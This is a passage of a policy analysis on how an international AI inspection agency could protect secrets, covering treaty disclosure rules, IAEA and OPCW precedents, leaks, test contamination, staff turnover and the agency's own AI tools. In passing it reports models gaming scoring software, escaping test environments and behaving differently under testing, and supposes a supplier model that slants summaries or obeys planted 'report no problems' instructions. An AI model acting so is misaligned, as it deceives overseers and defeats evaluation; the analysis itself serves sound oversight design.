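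ISIA would normally need a copy of the weights to test at its own facilities, and it would have to keep that copy secure. Testing at a monitored cluster should be the default because the weights could stay where they are. The summaries are a reasonable way to tell nearly 200 governments about a dangerous finding. But ISIA only "may" provide them, so a government that joined the treaty would have no right to learn anything about the tests.

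Changing a limit on training runs could reveal a secret. Suppose ISIA tested one company's small model and then cut the permitted size of training runs to a tenth. Competitors would infer that the company had found a way to get far more out of the same chips, and would start looking for it. ISIA could make this inference harder by revising its limits only on fixed dates, after testing several companies' models.

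A note to Article XIII quotes the IAEA Statute's ban on disclosing industrial secrets. But neither Article X nor Article XIII establishes classification levels or penalties for officials who leak trade secrets.

### The Director-General's power to disclose

The last paragraph of Article XIII lets ISIA's Director-General share detailed information with member states or the public if the Director-General judges that this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI". The article requires no vote, outside review or warning to the developer.

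Someone probably should have a power like this. Under rules like those of the OPCW and the IAEA, a government whose national champion had built something catastrophic could keep the finding from the public. A council vote on publishing it would take time, and the council might include that government. The power could also discourage governments from pressing ISIA to bury a finding, since the Director-General could publish it anyway.

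As drafted, though, the power is badly defined. The threshold is low, because a Director-General could sincerely believe that almost any alarming result "may" bear on extinction. It also doesn't account for the possibility that publishing details could increase the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project has a 2% chance of causing extinction and that exposing it would cut that to 1%. If the announcement included the project's method and ten other groups copied it, each adding 0.2 percentage points, the total would rise to about 3%. Announcing the project without the method would keep the benefit and avoid most of the added risk.

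The Director-General's power to disclose details is also too narrow, because it covers only risks of human extinction. If ISIA found that a model could shut down a country's hospitals, which might kill thousands of people, it could give member states a summary, but the Director-General could not release the details that the hospitals' engineers would need. A conscientious Director-General would be tempted to exaggerate the risk of extinction. And because the article permits disclosure without requiring it, a timid one could stay silent even when that risk was real.

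A better clause would treat governments and the public differently. The Director-General could immediately warn any government able to prevent mass deaths, with as much detail as it needed to act. Publishing technical details would require the agreement of two out of three cleared scientists, appointed in advance by the member states. If the scientists had not decided within 48 hours, the Director-General could publish a warning without the details. Because publication is irreversible, a short delay for a second opinion seems justified.

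### Borrowing from the IAEA and the OPCW

Wasil and colleagues compared five arms-control and export-control arrangements, including the IAEA and the OPCW, by purpose, powers, governance and record of violations. They did not compare confidentiality separately, and their account of the OPCW leaves out its secrecy rules. In their general lessons, however, they argue that agreements have to balance transparency against privacy.

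Wasil and colleagues expect governments to tolerate more intrusive checks as the perceived danger from AI grows. This is plausible, but danger also makes the secrets more sensitive. A government that believed a model could disable power grids would be keener to have rival models inspected but more reluctant to give foreigners access to its own. Wasil and colleagues accept that states may justifiably want to protect dangerous models' weights and some algorithmic insights. One of their suggestions is hardware that automatically alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code.

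In their account of the failed biological weapons protocol, the United States objected to the risk to companies' secrets and also argued that the protocol would verify too little, since a government could hide a weapons programme in facilities it did not have to declare. The objections are compatible, because a deal that exposes secrets and catches few violators is a bad one. An AI agency would have a better chance of winning consent if it could explain what each piece of confidential information would let it detect.

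Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three of them at length.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal database of public information | Public database of news, research, company announcements and leaks | High | Uses material already in circulation |
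| Voluntary reports from states | Extra public reports from developers, for example on incidents | Medium | Developers choose what to release |
| Itemised lists of nuclear material | Lists of the chips and other hardware in data centres | Low | Confidential, for a central authority only |

Krawec rated the hardware lists hardest because they need an authority that can compel companies to submit them. Keeping the lists confidential would make developers more willing to cooperate. The authority could check the lists against manufacturers' shipments. If a company had received 110,000 chips but listed only 100,000, inspectors would ask about the other 10,000 without seeing a model. A competitor could still learn from the lists how much computing power the company had.

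The database and the voluntary reports would be easier to start, but both change the IAEA's approach to secrecy. The IAEA keeps its database for its own analysts, whereas a public version that collected leaks would spread them further. Individually harmless items, such as a data centre's address, its power supply and the model being trained there, could also become sensitive in combination. States send their voluntary reports to the IAEA, but Krawec would have developers publish theirs, possibly with specific results of red-teaming (testers attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Such results should go to a restricted group first.

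*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in stages out of the safety institutes' network. It would begin by evaluating frontier models and later try out data centre inspections. Belfield expects evaluators to need structured access to models and perhaps the weights.

Belfield describes a way to monitor computing power while revealing much less. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip, and a chip that is busy with something else fails to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. If 1% of the chips a company had declared idle were secretly training a model, checking 300 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The technique could help find a hidden training run, but not a dangerous capability in a model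 the company had declared.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* outlines a body whose jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. The secretariat would request managed access to a site only if the evidence pointed to a violation, so law-abiding companies would give up few secrets. The first request for access would be sensitive, because investors and rivals who heard about it would learn that a company was under suspicion.

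### Rival inspectors or international civil servants

Governments have usually either inspected each other or given the job to an international organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares these arrangements using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did.

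Logistics partly explain the numbers. Two states can inspect each other with two teams, but ten states that all inspected one another would need 90 pairings of inspector and host. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, about 30 Americans lived for 13 years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors reported to their own governments, so each host had to assume that its rival would learn anything they learned. This was tolerable because the inspectors were checking what left the plants and did not need to study how the missiles were made.

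American and Chinese inspectors could count chips arriving at each other's data centres on similar terms, but they could hardly test each other's models, because good tests require the access a rival would most want. International civil servants would be more acceptable testers if the host believed they kept secrets from their own governments. After UNSCOM, a host would have reason to doubt that. Their pay is also a worry. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

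*Who watches the watchers*, an Effective Altruism Forum analysis of arms-control agreements, found that two-party agreements tended to have stronger inspections, while those with many members had more consultation and weaker powers to inspect. The analysis does not show that secrecy is the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if states allowed less access when more foreign governments were involved.

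Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with a permanent monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests. It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation or justify a request to a council, which would help protect intelligence sources.

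The test-ban organisation gives its members the raw recordings from its stations, and few governments mind if others see a record of an earthquake. Cloud computing data is more sensitive, because it could show who a company's customers were and when it was training a new model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify who would see it. The proposed AI agency would probably have to keep the raw data to itself and tell its members only that an alarm had gone off.

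### The designs side by side

The table shows how the main designs would handle both a model and any information inspectors learned about it. "Open" means that the description gives no rule. For the proposals by Trager and Miotti, it means that the summaries by Maas and Villalobos give no rule. Designs that monitor only hardware implicitly leave the model with its developer.

| Design | Who holds the model | Who sees raw results | Who may publish | Who punishes a leak |
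|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | The developer, unless a task needs the weights | The project's researchers, each seeing part | The project, after internal review | Open |
| Certified national regulators (Trager and others) | The developer | The national regulator | Open | Open; presumably national courts |
| Single world laboratory (Miotti) | The consortium | The consortium's staff | The consortium, once it has proved a result safe | Open |
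| Draft treaty (*Article X* and *Article XIII*) | The developer, and ISIA if it tests at its own site | ISIA officials | ISIA, in summaries for states; the Director-General, in detail | The treaty's violation procedure if someone exposes a whistleblower; otherwise open |
| Hardware lists (Krawec) | The developer | A central authority, which sees the lists only | Nobody | Open |
| OPCW-style body with a monitoring network (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | The developer | International inspectors | Open | Open |
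| Rival states inspecting each other | The developer | The rival government | Both governments, by agreement | The inspector's own government |

The last column has the fewest entries. Under rival inspections, a government could in theory punish its own inspectors, but it is unlikely to punish one for bringing home useful secrets. An international agency would probably have as much trouble punishing its staff as the OPCW does.

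Under the Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield's plan, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Members could adapt this rule to punish theft by suspending chip exports to a country whose government had stolen the agency's files. This would deter a country that depends on foreign chips far more than a written protest would. It would hardly affect the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or a state that could make good ones itself. The agency would also have to prove who stole the files, which might require revealing how it found out.

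## Leaks that lists of an agency's functions leave out

Typologies list what an agency would do, but the information it could leak depends on what it holds and who has access to it. Suppose two agencies both evaluate frontier models. One tests on each developer's premises and takes home a two-page conclusion, while the other keeps every transcript on a server at headquarters. A typology would classify them the same way, but a spy would learn far more from the second. A list of functions also leaves out the people who repair the agency's computers or supply its software, because their work isn't one of the agency's functions.

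The OPCW policy is a better starting point than a list of functions because it sorts information by how it arrives. Governments hand some over, inspectors pick some up at a site, and staff produce more by analysing both. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate information and power in a few hands. Inspectorates have already suffered spying and political leaks. An AI agency could also lose secrets through its stored files, tests, public behaviour, former staff and AI tools.

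### Many rivals' secrets in one place

A thief who breaks into an agency that tests five developers could get secrets from all five, instead of the one company's secrets they would get by breaking into a developer. The thief could also compare the five to see whose safeguards are weakest.

If every organisation has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, one of the five developers would lose its secrets about once every ten years. An agency with copies of everything would lose all five companies' secrets about once every fifty years, which would double the average rate of loss. The real increase would probably be larger, because an agency holding all five companies' secrets would attract more capable attackers.

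The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, suffered a break-in of this kind in late 2020. The hackers mainly wanted data on Covid-19 vaccines. They obtained documents about two rival vaccines, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and the other from Moderna, according to Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021). They got the documents through the regulator, and BioNTech said that nobody had breached its own systems or Pfizer's, as Mezher reported in *EMA hit by cyberattack, Pfizer-BioNTech documents accessed* (2020). EMA found that the hackers had reached only one computer application, but it held files from several companies, so keeping applications separate did not help much.

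Some of the files then appeared online. EMA said that individual e-mails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined material from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. EMA would have had to release the originals to prove this in detail. An AI agency could publish a hash of each file in advance, so that anyone could check whether a leaked copy was complete and unaltered. But the hash would also prove that an unaltered copy was genuine, so the agency should not publish one for a file whose contents it could never safely confirm.

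Hackers can also come across a large store of secrets they weren't looking for. In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. This exposed thousands of companies, among them Mercor, whose clients had included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor lost about four terabytes of data, which may have included details of how several competing clients trained their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

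As at chemical plants, the best protection against leaks is to hold less information. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices at the data centre, with the owner watching, instead of having the devices send data out. If an agency had to keep some data, it could store each developer's separately, with different keys and staff, and delete it on a fixed date.

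These precautions would make it harder to compare companies. If evaluators noticed that one model behaved differently when it knew it was being tested, they could not simply search other developers' files for the same behaviour. Spotting dangers common to all developers is one of the best reasons to have an international agency. A small team could run approved searches across all the stores and report only the number of matches, but this would be slower and the team would become a target.

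### Test questions and answer keys

A leaked test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose a model can answer 40% of 200 questions about cyberattacks, and 50 of the questions reach its developer. If the answers end up in the training data, the model gets all 50 right and about 60 of the remaining 150, so its score rises to 55% although it has become no more dangerous. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse those 50 questions, the score falls to 30% although the model is hardly any safer. A developer that wanted its model to be judged safe would have a motive to train it this way deliberately.

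Contamination of public tests is well documented. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data. The BIG-bench files contained a unique marker so that developers could filter them out, but this did not prevent the mistake. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, although many of the strongest models showed little difference.

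An agency's secret test questions should reach training data less often than public ones do. But a company could collect them from its own servers, and the agency might be slow to suspect a leak. The OPCW classifies its inspection plans as Protected. Test questions probably need stronger protection than that, because evaluators may use the same questions for years, while an inspection plan loses most of its value after the visit.

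Models may also look for the answers. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program faster, had found the correct answer inside the scoring software and returned that. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can escape a test environment and break into outside systems. An agency should therefore keep the answer key on a computer the model can't reach, and mark answers only after the test ends. This is easy for written answers but harder for an agent's work, because the scoring software often has to examine the system the agent is changing.

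To detect a leak, evaluators could hold back some questions and compare a model's results on those with its results on the old ones. If a model answers 70 of 100 old questions correctly but only 55 of 100 held-back questions of equal difficulty, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The agency would then have reason to retire the old questions.

Fresh questions are the surest remedy, but they take a lot of expert time. If an agency tested ten models a year with 200 new questions each, and each question took an expert three hours to write and check, the work would take 6,000 hours a year, or three to four experts working full-time. Changing the questions every year would also make it harder to tell whether models had become more dangerous. As a compromise, the agency could reuse a quarter of the questions and replace the rest.

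### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders such as rivals, investors and attackers can sometimes infer a secret finding from how the agency behaves after making it. Suppose the agency usually publishes a verdict within 30 days, and one verdict is late. If one model in 20 has a dangerous capability, and reviews run late for 80% of those models but only 10% of the others, the delay raises the probability that this model has the capability from 5% to about 30%.

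People also draw conclusions from silence. When Meta suspended its work with Mercor without commenting publicly, The Next Web wrote that the silence "speaks volumes" and reasoned that Meta must have judged the risk to its training methods greater than the drawbacks of stopping. That may be right, but such a guess can harm a company nearly as much as a confirmed report.

Publishing only an average can still reveal an individual developer's score. Suppose the agency reports that five developers averaged 30% on a cyberattack test. If four of them have announced their own scores of 20%, 20%, 25% and 25%, anyone can calculate that the fifth scored 60%.

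Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with whistleblowers. If only employees with something to report visited the inspectors, the company would know who they were. They suggest that the company regularly send all relevant employees to an office the inspectors control, for visits of equal length. With 500 employees making two half-hour visits a year, this would take only 500 hours plus travel. Seeing everyone would be impractical at a supplier with 100,000 employees, so the inspectors would have to choose whom to see and might miss someone who knew about a violation.

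An agency could treat its verdicts the same way, publishing each one 60 days after testing began, at the same length and in one of a few standard wordings. If it sometimes had to refuse to comment on a model, it would also have to refuse to comment on some harmless ones, so that people couldn't infer from a refusal that a model was dangerous.

The public would learn less under these rules, and developers of harmless models would wait longer for a verdict. The rules would also fail in an emergency, because an immediate warning reveals that the agency has found something urgent. The agency should accept that leak when a warning would let people protect themselves, and keep to the schedule when a warning would only alarm them.

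### Staff who leave

An inspector who returns a laptop still remembers what they learned. In 2025 the data company Scale AI sued Mercor, alleging that a departing executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). A company can look for evidence of downloads, but it would have no such record of an evaluator remembering that a rival had got better results by skipping one stage of training.

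AI researchers often move between competitors. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI after working on a new model architecture that had shown promising results, according to Love, Mascarenhas and Metz in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*. Nobody in the article accuses him of taking documents, but he almost certainly remembers the work.

Cooling-off rules make people wait before they take certain jobs or deal with certain organisations, and what they forbid varies widely. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreement restricts what former staff disclose, not where they work. For one year, senior American officials may not contact their former agency about its business, or represent or advise foreign entities, but this rule does not stop them from joining a company they regulated. Some British employment contracts do forbid work for a competitor. Because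 of such terms, John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind, could not start at Anthropic before 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*. Of these rules, only a ban on working for competitors would keep an evaluator's knowledge from a rival while it was still current.

The American rule applies only above a certain salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used this threshold to measure how much officials disliked the restriction. In 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just below it. The paper estimated that 49% of staff in those agencies gave up about $6,400 in pay to avoid the rule. People who would accept a pay cut to avoid a one-year limit might also turn down a job that came with one.

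The study also found that officials who wanted to keep future job options open were more lenient with the companies they regulated. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was exempt from the rule until 2013. When the exemption ended, its lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, apparently because they had less to gain from pleasing future employers. The researchers also used a model to estimate the effects of other policies.

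| Change to the one-year American rule | Leniency towards companies | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish it | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Keep it, but make lenient officials twice as likely to be caught | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

These numbers are rough. Another summary of the research, Drexel LeBow's *Closing Revolving Door*, estimates that abolishing restrictions increases leniency by almost 3%.

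Stricter limits on later employment may have greater drawbacks. Some American states restrict where the commissioners who regulate electricity companies can work afterwards. Law and Long found in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) that commissioners in those states had less expertise and served shorter terms. The benefit to customers was small. Law and Long (2012) found that the laws lowered industrial electricity prices temporarily and did not affect household prices.

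None of this research measured leaks, so it is better evidence about the drawbacks of cooling-off rules than about how well they protect secrets. An AI agency would also recruit from a much better-paid profession. If 15 evaluators left each year and the agency paid each $130,000 to stay away from developers for 12 months, it would spend about $2 million a year, which seems affordable. But an evaluator with a $1 million offer would still lose $870,000, so some of the best candidates would never apply.

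CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should depend on the agency and on the person's new role. For an AI agency, they should also depend on what the person saw. An evaluator who had only questioned models through an interface might need no ban, while one who had read training code could wait a year after she last read it, spending part of that year on other work at the agency. Staff might respond by avoiding the most sensitive files, much as American officials avoided the salary threshold, so the agency would probably have to pay more for that work.

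A ban on former examiners joining AI companies would have to include the companies they had examined. An examiner who joined one of them would not be taking its secrets to a rival, but she would bring the agency's test questions with her.

A ban would be much harder to enforce against governments. The American restriction on advising foreign entities has no equivalent here, because an international civil servant's own government is also an outside party. The agency could bar former evaluators from working on AI for any intelligence service for a few years, but it would depend on those services to disclose whom they had hired.

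### The agency's own AI tools

An agency would probably need AI to read its own files. If a year's tests produced 10,000 transcripts of 20 pages each, a person reading 300 pages a day would need about three years to read them. The quickest solution would be to send them to a leading commercial model. The transcripts would then pass through the servers of a company that the agency might be testing, or whose rivals it might be testing. Even if the company promised not to keep the transcripts, some of its engineers might be able to read them, and a court or security service in its home state might order it to hand them over.

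The software that connects an agency to a model is another weak point. Malicious versions of one such program, LiteLLM, were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web, but they were designed to collect passwords and cloud keys from any computer that installed them. The EU's computer emergency team linked a breach at the European Commission to the same hacking campaign. An agency could lose its files this way even if the company that supplied the model was honest.

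A tool can also break the need-to-know rule inside the agency. If staff connect an assistant to all the agency's files so that it can answer questions and cite documents, an evaluator who works on one developer could ask why another developer's model scored so well and get a helpful answer. The assistant should be able to search only the files that the person asking may read, even though this would make it less useful.

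The supplier's model could also distort the agency's findings. It might understate evidence against its own maker, and nobody would notice without reading the originals. Some transcripts might contain an instruction for any AI that reads them to report no problems, and the model might follow it.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, recommends small models for well-defined tasks. It lists information security among the constraints on inspectors' use of AI and says people must keep control of the conclusions. It sets no rules for outside suppliers, though the IAEA has avoided leaks through a supplier with its chatbot by running the model offline.

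The OPCW's rules for outside experts and laboratories require secrecy agreements, notice to the state, and authorisation of each outsider's access by the Director-General or a delegated official. If an AI supplier's engineers could read the agency's files, they would seem to count as outsiders too, and the agency could hardly carry out these steps for thousands of transcripts.

Running a model with public weights on computers with no outside connection would be simpler. Such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so they would miss more, and the agency would have to buy and maintain the hardware. They also come from companies in particular countries. Disconnecting the computers would stop a hidden function in the model from sending files out, but it would not prevent biased summaries.

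The agency could give each transcript to two models from rival countries and have staff read those on which the models disagreed. If the models disagreed on 4% of the 10,000 transcripts, one person would need about 27 working days to read the 8,000 pages. Staff would also have to read a random sample of the others, because both models could make the same mistake.

### An invented evaluation file

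In this invented example, an international AI agency tests Cedar, an unreleased model from a company called Northgate. The agency asks Cedar 200 secret questions and then lets it try 40 times to break into a simulated network. Cedar succeeds 14 times. In one attempt it exploits an unknown flaw in a program that 50,000 organisations use. Two evaluators also read Northgate's notes on the model's architecture to learn how much of its reasoning it writes down. The agency sorts the file as follows.

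| Item | Who may see it | How long it stays secret | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: 14 successes in 40 attempts | The evaluators and Northgate see the exact score; member governments see "between 20% and 50%" | The exact score until the scheduled report, 60 days after testing began | Northgate loses some customers, and thieves learn that Cedar is worth stealing |
| Transcripts of the 14 successes | Four evaluators, Northgate's safety team and one outside reviewer | Until nobody can use Cedar, with a review every year | Criminals get worked examples of attacks that they can adapt |
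| Method: the questions and the prompts that defeated Cedar's safeguards | The evaluators see everything; Northgate sees only the prompts | The questions while the agency still uses them; the prompts until they no longer work | Experts spend 600 hours replacing the questions, and earlier scores become doubtful |
| The flaw | The program's maintainers at once; national cyber defence agencies once they can act on it | Until 30 days after the repair is ready | $100 million before the repair, if each organisation loses $2,000; $5 million once 95% have installed it |
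| Architecture notes | Two evaluators, on Northgate's premises | Three years, unless Northgate can justify longer | A rival saves $40 million of research, and other developers stop showing evaluators their notes |

If the agency kept all this in one document, the warning about the flaw would fall under the same restrictions as the architecture notes. OPCW policy addresses this by either classifying each paragraph separately or moving the secrets into an annex. The agency would do better to keep five separate files, so that no one has to remove the other four correctly before sending one.

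The transcript that contains the flaw also shows how Cedar found it, so the agency should write a new description of the flaw for the maintainers instead of copying an extract.

The timing of the warning could also identify Cedar. If the maintainers thanked the agency by name in March, when Cedar was the only model under test, readers could guess which model had found the flaw. The agency could report the flaw through a national cyber defence agency and ask the maintainers not to say where it came from. The maintainers would have less reason to trust an anonymous report, so it would need to include an input that reliably crashes the program.

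Northgate might object to governments seeing even the range of scores before release. The agency should share the range anyway, because it reveals nothing about how Cedar works and governments need time to prepare. Northgate would have a better case if the agency wanted to explain the score by mentioning a feature of Cedar's architecture. The two evaluators who read the notes could then rewrite the explanation to say only that Cedar's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its actions.

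If the maintainers have no fix after 120 days, the agency could publish the program's name and advise organisations to disconnect it where they can, while keeping the flaw itself secret. Publishing the name would tell attackers where to look, so the agency should first offer to pay for help with the fix.
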